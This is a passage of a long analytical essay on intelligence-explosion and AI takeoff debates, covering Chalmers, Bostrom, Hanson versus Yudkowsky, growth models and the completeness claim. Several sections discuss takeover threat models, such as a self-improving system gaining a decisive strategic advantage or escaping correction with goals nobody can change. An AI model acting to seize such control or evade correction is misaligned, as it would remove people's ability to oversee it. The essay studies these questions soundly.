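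The argument also supports a fast takeoff less than its name suggests, because nothing in it determines how long each generation takes. To get "soon after", Chalmers added the premise that the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains. He thought years was a reasonable estimate but chose decades to be conservative. Someone who thinks, as More did, that large gains in intelligence could take decades can accept the whole argument and still reject Vinge's timescale of a day or two.

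### McDermott's objection

Chalmers's paper drew 26 published commentaries. Hanson objected that its conclusion was too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural progress would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in three centuries. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone now alive, but the gap would be much smaller than the one between a mouse and a human.

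The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a more technical objection. His "Theorem (informal statement)" is that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP (McDermott 2012). P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. Constructing a large timetable is a typical example, because it is easy to check a timetable for clashes but may be very hard to construct one without them. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no program can quickly solve every case of the hardest problems in NP. If an extendible method had to produce a program that could, there would then be no extendible methods.

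Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, replied that McDermott's formal definition demanded too much. It required each improved program to quickly solve every problem in one of these hardest classes, up to a size that grew with each step. An intelligence explosion needs only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people, and people can't solve such problems quickly either. In chess, for example, nobody has worked out perfect play, yet programs beat every human. Muehlhauser reported that he sent the reply to McDermott and that McDermott agreed with it.

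McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit, and that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a ceiling. Chalmers answered that he needed an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+, which requires only a little extendibility. He had also defined each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so within his argument the gains can't shrink below that amount.

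That is logically correct, but it leaves open whether there will always be a next generation that meets the definition. If real improvements get smaller, at some point there won't be. Chalmers accepted that critics could attack the premise that there will always be such a generation, but said that McDermott's point about limits had given them no reason to.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

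Yudkowsky had reached much the same question by 2013, when he published the long paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. *New report*, the post that announced it, calls the central issue "reinvestable returns on cognitive investments". An investor wants to know what return a sum of money will earn and whether they can reinvest it. Yudkowsky asked the same about effort put into making a mind smarter, and whether the process would die out or grow explosively.

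Bostrom gave the problem its best-known form the following year, in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, whether from the people working on it or from the system itself. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. When it is high, a lot of effort brings only a small gain. The *crossover* is Bostrom's term for the point after which the system contributes most of the effort.

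Here is an example with invented numbers. A project's staff supply 10 units of effort a year, and the system adds one unit a year for each point of its own intelligence. At 10 points it contributes as much as the staff do, so this is the crossover. Recalcitrance at that moment is 10 units of effort per point. If the system contributed nothing and recalcitrance stayed the same, the staff would need 80 years to raise it from 10 points to 90. With the system's help, the time depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

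| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time from 10 points to 90 |
|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 5.9 years |
| Stays at 10 | 16 years |
| Rises in proportion | 64 years |

In the top row, intelligence would become infinite a year later. In the bottom row, the system supplies nine times as much effort as the staff by the end but saves only 16 of the 80 years, because the work gets harder almost as fast as the effort grows.

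Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply, because investors would pour money into a promising system and the system would then start helping to improve itself. He also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low near human level. A single missing insight might have been holding back progress. Once the system could read well, it could absorb the contents of a library, and if it ran on modest hardware, its owners could rent much more. These are plausible reasons for a burst of progress, but each works only once. After the system has read the library and filled the available computers, recalcitrance might rise again. The formula can't settle whether it would, because recalcitrance is only a name for the effort a gain in intelligence takes, and that effort still has to be measured.

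### EURISKO, evolution and chess

The only self-improving program that Yudkowsky could point to in 1998 was EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It worked with rules of thumb, including some for inventing new rules and revising existing ones, even themselves. With Lenat's help, it designed fleets that won a national tournament in a space-battle game two years running. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have given a 5 percent chance of a singularity when Lenat ran it. Instead, it stopped making progress. He thought this was because it couldn't program itself to work in new fields, which fitted his idea of an architectural bottleneck. EURISKO is a precedent for the stall in his forecast, but it never got past the bottleneck, so it is no evidence that a sharp rise comes afterward.

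Human evolution is the one case in which intelligence reached the human level. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over about three million years. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky treats this growth as evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would keep adding it only if the benefit of each addition outweighed the extra energy it needed. On this reading, there was no sign of sharply diminishing returns on the way from apes to humans.

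The evidence is suggestive, but it concerns reproductive success, and intelligence could improve that for reasons unrelated to how easy intelligence is to increase. If early humans mostly competed with one another, for example, a slightly better brain might have been useful just because rivals were getting smarter too. Chalmers argued more modestly that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit of possible intelligence so recently. This is a reason to doubt that the limit is at the human level, but progress beyond that level could still be slow.

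The best measurements come from chess. In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out on the blog of CITP, Princeton's center for technology policy, that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen along an almost straight line for more than thirty years. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win about 64 percent of the time. Over those decades, computing power had grown exponentially and the algorithms had improved at a similar rate, so exponential growth in inputs had produced only linear growth in playing strength.

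Felten then supposed that designing machines was like playing chess, so that a machine's skill as a designer would rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence would then grow barely faster than a straight line over time. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would rise almost in proportion to intelligence, as in the bottom row of the table. Felten admitted that nobody knew whether machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible, and he thought the possibility was enough to refute Good's "unquestionably". Thorstad later made a broader version of the argument, citing research by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found the same logarithmic pattern in Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modeling.

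How discouraging this is depends on the scale, as Chalmers had warned. Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Felten called Elo the natural measure of chess skill, but skill at designing minds has no natural measure, and a designer's improvement might look linear on one scale and explosive on another. Felten's argument does show that anyone who predicts an explosion has to specify which quantity will grow explosively.

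The chess record also bears on the dispute between More and Yudkowsky. A program beat the world champion in 1997, roughly in the middle of Felten's period, and ratings kept rising at about the same rate afterward. The comparison is limited because people were improving the programs the whole time. A chess program that plays better isn't any better at writing chess programs, so the feedback that Yudkowsky cared about was missing.

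### Programs that rewrite themselves

Some recent systems have that feedback in a small way. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming assistant that combines a language model with ordinary code that controls how the model reads files, makes changes and checks its work. It is named partly after a theoretical design that Chalmers had mentioned as an example of self-improvement below human level. The system rewrites this ordinary code, tests the new version on programming problems, and keeps a collection of versions to modify further. On a standard set of real software repairs, its success rate rose from 20 percent to 50 percent.

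The researchers also ran a version in which the original assistant did all the rewriting, so that improvements in programming didn't feed back into the search for more improvements, and it gained less. This is direct, small-scale evidence that getting better at programming can make a system better at improving itself, which Chalmers assumed and More doubted. But the language model, which supplied most of the intelligence, stayed the same throughout. The system could change how it used its abilities but couldn't give itself a better model, and Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to stall in a similar position.

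Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to propose and test better algorithms. One of these sped up a key calculation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which shortened the training by about 1 percent. Gemini had thus helped to speed up the training of its own successors, but the gain was tiny compared with what the proportionality thesis would require, and faster training does not in itself make a model smarter. Stronger models may find larger gains, but earlier models may already have found the easiest ones.

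## One project or the whole economy, and what speed meant for safety

When AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training, Google got the benefit first. Models of self-improvement usually describe how fast a system gets better, but not whether its owner leaves everyone else behind or the whole world improves together.

The speed of a takeoff is a separate question from how concentrated it is. Yudkowsky expected a fast, concentrated takeoff, with one project advancing rapidly while the rest of the world hardly changed. Hanson also expected very fast change, but across the whole economy. A slow takeoff could still end with one government or company in charge, if it gained a little on its rivals every year for decades. More, who predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", pointed out in 1998 that the effect on the world would depend on the number of superintelligences as well as how far each one outperformed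 people. He thought a lone superintelligence would hardly speed up the economy.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson projected a world economy that doubles every couple of weeks, though readers can easily assume he expected slow change because he opposed Yudkowsky for so long.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) used estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over the past two million years. The economist Brad De Long had derived most of them from population figures, because for most of history people lived near subsistence and output per person hardly changed. Hanson found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fitted the estimates well. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains over the previous 550 million years.

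| Mode | Doubling time | Speedup over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 145 times |
| Next mode, if there is one | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Assumed to match one of the three above |

The last row comes from dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each of the three earlier speedups, which gives between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks per doubling, world output would become almost seven million times larger in a year. Hanson admitted that this sounded fantastic, but he thought forecasts of farming and industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

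The table's industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, though world output was doubling about every 15, because Hanson's preferred model places the present in the middle of a long, slow changeover from farming. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he applied speedups of 60 to 250 times to the observed 15 years and concluded that the economy would soon double in "a week to a month". Those numbers give three weeks to three months, and his stated range fits the older 6.3-year figure better.

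The choice of model matters even more. A simpler model, which adds four exponentials together, fitted the same history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. It implied that the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which first announced the idea, gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time in days. So a doubling time of about two weeks comes from one model that Hanson liked, and four years was also compatible with his data.

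Hanson tested his models using only data up to 1900. His preferred model predicted that world output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. The model estimated the industrial doubling time almost perfectly, at 6.4 years, but its date for when industry would fully take over was forty years too late. He concluded that his growth rates were more reliable than his dates. In one text of June 1998 he put the next transition about a century and a half away, while in another he said it might come within fifty years or so.

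Growth may have accelerated continuously rather than in separate modes. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short essay, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, followed by a slowdown to 20 or more. This looks more like von Foerster's population curve than like a farming era with a constant doubling time of 900 years. If growth accelerated continuously and then stalled, there is no typical jump to project forward. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had modeled the same history thought the data so bad that elaborate mathematics might reveal no more than informal argument.

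Hanson also had a reason, independent of curve fitting, to expect a jump. An economy has so many parts that improving one does little for the whole. Manufacturing made up less than a tenth of the American economy, so in his view even molecular nanotechnology couldn't change the overall growth rate much. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so machines that could replace most human labor would affect nearly everything. Hanson thought these machines would most likely be uploads, and his argument didn't require them to be more intelligent than people. Factories could produce uploads much faster than parents can raise children, their cost would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and a growing economy would put more effort into improving computers.

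In 1998, Hanson had argued to Vinge that faster or smarter thinking lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, and so raises output once. Suppose an economy doubles every 15 years and better computers suddenly make it 50 percent larger. It's now about nine years ahead of schedule, but it still takes 15 years to double again. Hanson allowed that growth might speed up as the world economy gets bigger, but said this effect had been at work for millennia, so it gave no reason to expect more than the usual acceleration. The 1998 argument doesn't apply to uploads, because the economy can keep buying more of them. Each increase in output pays for more workers, who produce more output, so the growth rate itself can rise.

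### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

The two men exchanged posts on these questions in June 2008 and had their main debate late that year. They argued in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and in 2013 Yudkowsky's institute published the posts as an e-book, according to the LessWrong page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky called the event he expected "foom" and defined it as a "fast, local increase in capability", in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. Hanson mostly objected to "local", the idea that the increase would be concentrated in one place. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he described the claim as being that a cheap and unnoticed machine in a basement could become able to take over the world in, say, a weekend, though Yudkowsky's definition doesn't mention a basement or require that the machine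 go unnoticed.

In June 2008 Yudkowsky explained why he wouldn't extend Hanson's graph. Throughout history, he argued, whatever did the designing had stayed nearly fixed while its products improved. Natural selection designs animals, but animals rarely change how natural selection works, though he counted the invention of sex as one of the few exceptions. Human brains invented science, but science has not rebuilt the brain. An AI that understood and rewrote all of its own code would end that pattern. He therefore thought it made no sense to predict a one-month doubling time without knowing what the next big invention would be. He could believe in a doubling time of about seven years if it were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he thought a month far too slow for a self-improving AI with nanotechnology.

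Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's theory seemed to make wrong predictions about the past. If changes to the designing process matter most, writing and science should have caused the great accelerations. But few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little to help farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry began when the economy became large and dense enough to support networks of specialists. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was overinterpreting him and that farming hadn't crossed his mind when he listed the major innovations. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a change to the designing process to cause a speedup in the future if such changes hadn't in the past.

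That was a fair question, and it left Yudkowsky's theory with little historical support, though he could hardly have had much when he was predicting something without precedent. Hanson also complained, more importantly for their dispute, that even if the theory was right about growth rates, Yudkowsky had not yet explained what it implied for "transition inequality", meaning how unevenly the gains would be distributed.

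Whether one project could pull ahead of everyone else depends partly on whether AI progress comes from a few deep insights or many small ones. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about this on the Extropians list in 1998 (Finney et al.). Hanson thought AI research needed "lots of little insights", which take years of reading and experience to build up, whereas Yudkowsky was counting on "a few big wins". John Clark, also on the list, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Clark was right that a need for many small insights doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. But it makes a takeoff led by one project less likely, because that project would have to make thousands of discoveries before anyone else did.

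Hanson returned to this in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. He thought of intelligence as the combined effect of many separate mental tools, with no single place where a project could improve it. As a comparison, he described someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry would involve iron and coal, and who might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and ruling the town with it. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* also describes the scenario he doubted, which begins when a small team finds "a big innovation in AI software architecture" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

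Yudkowsky's best evidence for big wins was the human brain. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he wrote that chimpanzees share about 95 percent of human genes, yet a chimpanzee can't do in 100 years what a human does in 95. A fairly small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference. Hanson interpreted the same case as evidence for sharing. He thought human mental tools resemble those of other primates but differ just enough to let people pass on what they learn, and that the accumulated knowledge of many people explains the rest of the difference. Both explanations fit, because the brain changed and culture began to accumulate in the same lineage. A human raised without any culture would be a fairer comparison with a chimpanzee, and would achieve much less than other people do.

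The last disagreement was about how easily improvements would spread between projects. Hanson expected a company with better software to sell access to it, which would earn money for further research but also help its competitors. If it kept the software secret, it would lose that income. Either way, he couldn't see how a small project would improve its software faster than the rest of the world put together. But he acknowledged that software is fragile and that a component written for one system often fails in another. If so, many of a project's improvements might be useless to others even if it published them.

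Whether one project can overtake the rest of the world depends on the difference between their growth rates. If a project starts with a millionth of the world's capacity for innovation and doubles its capacity every week while everyone else's doubles every month, it matches the rest of the world in about six months. If both double every week, the project's share stays at a millionth despite its rapid growth.

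A real precedent is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who built tools that were supposed to help his team build better tools. His team didn't advance faster than the rest of the computer industry. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky said this was because Engelbart's improvements hadn't sped up his engineering enough to sustain another round. He conceded that most AIs would fail to take off for the same reason. Hanson answered that it was then an open question which AIs would succeed.

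### How a lead becomes control

Sandberg's 1998 comment gave the most useful general treatment of concentration, comparing how fast people invent with how fast inventions spread. If technology builds on itself faster than others can copy it, the gap between leaders and followers widens, and one small group might eventually dominate. Trade, published research and imitation work against this. In 1980s Sweden, for instance, people nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because hardly anyone but the rich had one. By 1998, a sizable part of the population did. The technologies Sandberg looked at were also spreading faster than earlier ones had.

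Knowing how something works isn't always enough to copy it, though. Damien Sullivan observed in the open discussion that Western companies made products that other countries couldn't, even where people there understood them, because production relied on mass literacy, dependable contracts and trust between strangers. Those conditions spread slowly. Sandberg thought that specialization limited how far a small group could get ahead, since it would lack experts in most of the fields it needed. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. A superintelligence that could copy itself might escape that limit, because each copy could learn a different field.

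Sandberg's comparison also shows how speed and concentration affect each other. The table gives the leader's advantage, assuming that everyone improves at the same rate and that followers can copy everything the leader does, but only after a delay.

| Capability doubles every | Followers one month behind | Followers one year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.4 percent | 5 percent |
| Year | 6 percent | 2 times |
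| Month | 2 times | About 4,100 times |
| Two weeks | 4.5 times | About 70 million times |

A year's lead is worth very little at ordinary rates of growth, but it could be overwhelming at the rates Hanson projected, even if the followers grew as quickly as the leader. So Hanson's argument against a small project outgrowing the world doesn't remove the danger from a large project that enters the fast period first. To address that danger, he needed his other claim, that trade and imitation would keep the delay between leader and followers short.

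Bostrom used two terms for the danger. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be an AI, a dictatorship or even a democratic world government. The second term was in use before his book, and Mitchell Porter joked about Bostrom's "singleton thesis" on the Extropians list in September 1998. Bostrom expected the leading project to be years or decades ahead of the next one, as countries had been with nuclear weapons and rockets. If the takeoff lasted only weeks or months, the first project would finish it before any rival began. Bostrom thought a singleton would then be likely, unless the rivals had agreed beforehand to collaborate.

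Sandberg also used the example of nuclear weapons, but he drew the opposite lesson. The United States built them first and still couldn't stop other countries from building their own. To dominate, he argued, the owner of a technology must be far enough ahead to prevent rivals from catching up, able to detect them, and willing to use its power even if desperate people might strike back irrationally. But the American monopoly lasted only four years, and nuclear weapons couldn't help design better ones. A self-improving AI could design better AI, so a four-year monopoly on it could turn out very differently. Sandberg's stronger argument was that there would be plenty of earlier research, prototypes and competing groups, so the winner would probably not start with a lead of years.

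### Warning time and the chance to learn

If people need six months to notice a fault in an AI, find its cause and correct it, they could do this twenty times during a ten-year takeoff but not once during a hard takeoff, which Vinge took to mean one lasting under a hundred hours. In a hard takeoff, the designers would have to get everything important right in advance. If a single system then gained control, its goals would decide the outcome and nobody would be strong enough to correct them.

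A later round of the debate was between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on that round, concludes that people who expect a slower takeoff should worry less about perfecting every technical detail beforehand and more about being able to steer governments and companies as new technology arrives. Yudkowsky doubted that gradual progress would give much warning. The essay illustrates his point with an AI whose IQ triples every year, though outsiders can measure it only roughly. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it. When it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The growth is regular throughout, but people would notice little until the last year.

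Hanson's scenario gives some warning, but not much. He calculated in IEEE Spectrum that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. A government that passed one budget a year could hardly manage an economy that doubled every month, and Hanson expected fast machine minds to sideline slow committees and regulators.

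Hanson was more hopeful about who would be in control. He argued that wars usually break out between separate nations or ethnic groups, and that nobody fears short people will murder tall people in their sleep, because the two trade, make friends and marry. Robots in the same economy would likewise have little reason to exterminate humans. But tall and short people need each other's work. Hanson also predicted that if machines took over every task, wages would fall too low for most people to live on, so they would need income from land and shares. Their safety would then depend on whether much faster and more numerous minds continued to respect their property.

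In 2005 Vinge wrote that a hard takeoff frightened him because its abruptness would make it more like a natural disaster than a social or technological change. Its warning signs would be like those of an avalanche or an earthquake, so it might be impossible to plan for. It could start as a side effect of an innocent experiment, a marketing success that nobody had fully intended, or the chaotic end of an arms race. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff.

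Vinge still thought bans on research were futile, and recommended intelligence amplification, which meant making people smarter. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without any thought of the singularity. Amplified researchers might keep up with events as the runaway came closer. He admitted this might not slow the transition at all, but it could mean somebody was still thinking carefully about what was going on. Very large numbers of people could also watch and give advice over the Internet.

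Vinge's friend Mike Gannis raised a worry that Vinge himself had mentioned in 1993, that amplified humans would still carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains. Vinge accepted the objection and proposed two ways to reduce the danger. One was to encourage public research, since nobody could prevent secret military work. The other was to spread the benefits as widely as possible, so that no small group became superhuman by itself. The second proposal would be sensible at any speed, because it addresses concentration of power. But amplification is a doubtful route to a soft takeoff on Vinge's own account, because he had told the Extropians in 1998 that it might develop slowly and then become explosive.

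A slow takeoff has dangers of its own. In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky argued that the stage to fear was Horizon, the long period before a seed AI takes off. It could tear societies apart and bring a threat of nanotechnological war that would make nuclear annihilation "look sane". He thought a quick transition through AI would avoid these dangers. The quick transition didn't worry him because he hoped that a superintelligence would discover the right values by itself, though he later gave up that hope. His description of the slow stage doesn't depend on it. Extra years give people time to correct mistakes, but they also give rival states time to build weapons, and competing companies may ignore warnings if stopping would mean losing their lead.

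Calls in 2026 to slow down AI development rest on the same reasoning about time. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Evaluators need time to find problems before the next system arrives, and companies need to coordinate because one that slowed down alone might only give its lead to another.

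## The claim that knowledge would become complete, and how it was used

Proposals to slow down assume that people could use the extra time to avoid mistakes. In the 1990s Yudkowsky saw little point in extra time, because he expected superintelligent machines to discover for themselves what was worth doing. His view was one version of the *completeness claim*. It holds that soon after superintelligence arrives, superhuman minds will know everything there is to know, or be able to build everything that can exist. People in the debate often mentioned the claim, usually as somebody else's opinion. It has four versions:

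- *Laws*: superhuman minds know every law of nature.
- *Consequences*: they know everything that follows from those laws.
- *Capabilities*: they can build anything that physics permits.
- *Values*: they know what is truly worth doing.

A mind could have one of these without the others. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that physicists already knew the laws behind the whole of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. He was claiming knowledge of the laws but not of their consequences. Swordsmiths made good steel for centuries without knowing any of the laws that explain it.

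### Henry Adams's limit of thought

The American historian Henry Adams predicted a date for the end of intellectual progress in his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". He finished it on 1 January 1909, and it appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams borrowed the idea of phases from physical chemistry. He supposed that thought passes from one form to another, as ice turns to water and water to steam, and that it moves faster in each new phase. By his reckoning, the forces at society's disposal had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, which meant doubling every ten years.

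Adams then assumed that the length of each phase, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years had led to a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase would last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917. The Ethereal Phase after that would last roughly four more years, so Adams calculated that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000 instead, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

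The calculation doesn't work, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Measured in months, the Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600, so the next phase would last 60 months and the one after it less than eight. Thought would then have reached its limit in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. Measured in decades, the same rule gives 1978. The arithmetic also gives no reason for the Ethereal Phase to be the last. The next phases would last about 2 years, 1.4 years and 1.2 years, and since none would be shorter than a year, they would go on forever, whereas Yudkowsky's halving series approaches a definite date.

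Adams didn't say that people would know everything in 1921. He thought the Ethereal Phase might mean only that thought would turn to itself, as pure mathematics and metaphysics, perhaps followed by a very long stationary period. He also thought people might instead gain "control of cosmic forces on a cosmic scale", which is close to the Capabilities version. He left it to physicists to find the right formula. Burich (1987) traces some of the confusion over Adams's mixture of science and history to his love of paradox, so Adams may have meant the date no more seriously than von Foerster meant Friday the 13th.

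### Who asserted which version

The best-known forecast that physicists would soon know all the basic laws came from outside the singularity debate. In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in 1980, Stephen Hawking said that a complete theory of physics might be available by the end of the century. He based this on recent theories of gravity. He discussed computers only at the end of the lecture, where he suggested that they might take over theoretical physics altogether and that human theorists might soon have no role in it, even if the subject continued.

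Damien Sullivan recalled in his 1998 comment that Yudkowsky had believed superhuman "Powers" could work out why there is something instead of nothing. Yudkowsky may well have said so, but *Re: Singularity-worship*, his list post of 3 December 1996, mentions the First Cause only as a comparison, to explain what an ultimate goal would be like.

In November 1996, someone on the Extropians list asked Yudkowsky what the point would be of having more than one of "these all-knowing beings". His reply, in *Re: Zones of Thought*, neither accepted nor rejected the description. He wrote that smarter minds would invent still smarter ones, so "everything goes to infinity". He also compared the Powers' memory to human sight. A person looking at a bear takes in millions of points of color at once, and he doubted the Powers would settle for less.

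Three weeks later he gave a more exact account. He defined a *Perceptual Transcend* as a step after which everything a mind could previously have invented is obvious to it, and everything it could previously have understood is obvious in retrospect. A mind one such step beyond humans would perceive the whole of human knowledge "in a single flash of experience". He thought this would need little more than a great deal of computing power. But the claim covers only what people already know, and a mind could absorb all of that and still have most things left to discover. Sullivan made this objection using a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a branching tree of provable statements grows inside a square that contains all truths. A newborn Power might find every branch of human knowledge obvious and quickly add several more, but it would still not have reached every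 truth in the square.

Yudkowsky came closest to the Consequences version in *Singularity Analysis*. He asked whether hope and fear would survive in a mind that instantly knew "the exact probability of every statement", and added that it would make little difference if the mind knew only the approximate probability of most statements. This was a thought experiment about emotions, not a prediction that such a mind would exist. David Brin used the word "omniscient" in the colloquium, but only in passing, while imagining how parents might feel about godlike descendants. Damien Broderick, by contrast, thought science would be one of the great pleasures of an endless life, because there might be no limit to what people could discover.

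The Capabilities version has a much clearer source. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described *assemblers*, the programmable machines on which molecular nanotechnology would depend. He wrote that they would let people build almost anything the laws of nature allow to exist. He also expected AI systems to do engineering a million times as fast as the human brain. He predicted that many areas of technology would then reach the limits of natural law "in a brief time", and that progress in them would stop on "a lofty plateau of achievement". Drexler asserted this in his own voice and gave a mechanism and a rough timescale, but he limited the claim to many areas of engineering and did not extend it to science.

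By 1998, according to Michael Nielsen, people often claimed that anything the laws of physics allow would become possible after the singularity. He didn't name anyone who had said it.

Bostrom later stated a more careful version, the *technological completion conjecture*, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), and again in *Superintelligence*. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people or their successors will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. He used *technological maturity* for the state in which a civilization has nearly all of them. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as cheap space travel, so it doesn't require anybody to build every possible product, and it has no date. Bostrom pointed out that it could be false if a possible technology were too hard to develop even with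 unlimited effort, or if nobody ever developed it although research on other things continued.

Yudkowsky asserted the Values version outright in *Singularity Analysis*, predicting that superintelligences would eventually act on a goal that they "know, not hypothesize" to be right. He was more cautious in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), where he wrote that the first enhanced minds might last only months or days before they created the next step, and that "whatever the ultimate ends of existence, we might live to see them".

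### Whether completion is possible

A finite list of laws might cover everything that happens in nature, so the Laws version could come true, but nobody could be sure that it had. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles of their subject. Over the next eleven years they discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Einstein published special relativity.

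The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that knowledge has no end. He regards every scientific theory as a guess that has survived criticism so far but may still contain errors. A better theory raises questions that nobody could have asked before. For example, nobody could ask why the universe's expansion is accelerating until astronomers knew about the expansion. Deutsch concludes that people will always be near the beginning of what there is to know. His argument is strong against anyone who claims to have complete knowledge, because a mind can't check its theories against evidence it has never seen. It's weaker as a proof that there will always be new fundamental laws. The list of laws might end without anyone being able to tell, while new questions kept arising in mathematics, history or art.

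The Consequences version fails more clearly, because people can know the laws without knowing what follows from them. Nielsen's examples help to show this. Physicists, including the best in the world, took about 55 years to notice the rule against copying unknown quantum states, although they already had all the facts it follows from. (James Park had published a proof in 1970, but hardly anyone read it.) The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a machine turns state *a* into *aa*, and state *b* into *bb*. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must turn the combination *a* + *b* into *aa* + *bb*. But two copies of *a* + *b* would be *aa* + *ab* + *ba* + *bb*, which is a different state.

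A superintelligence might find such things much sooner, but some questions would defeat it however long it worked. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose some program *H* can always give the right answer.
2. Then a programmer can write another program, *D*, that asks *H* what *D* itself will do and then does the opposite. If *H* predicts that *D* will stop, *D* runs forever. If *H* predicts that *D* will run forever, *D* stops.
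3. Either way *H* is wrong about *D*, so no such *H* can exist.

Mathematicians call a problem like this *undecidable*. A faster or cleverer computer can't solve it either, because the proof applies to every program. The proof also rules out a computer that can calculate the exact probability of every statement. Whether a program stops is a mathematical fact, so its exact probability must be 1 or 0, and calculating it would settle whether the program stops, which *H* can't do. The proof doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's milder alternative of approximate probabilities for most statements.

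Undecidable problems also come up outside the theory of programs. Nielsen mentioned that no algorithm can classify all topological spaces, which are shapes that mathematicians treat as the same if one can be smoothly stretched into the other. There is also an example in physics. In some materials, particles need at least a certain amount of energy to leave their lowest state, while in others any amount is enough. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can always tell which kind a material is, even from a complete description of how its particles interact. Their result is about idealized materials of infinite size, so it doesn't prevent anyone from measuring a real sample. But it does mean that even with complete knowledge of the laws, we couldn't work out all of their consequences.

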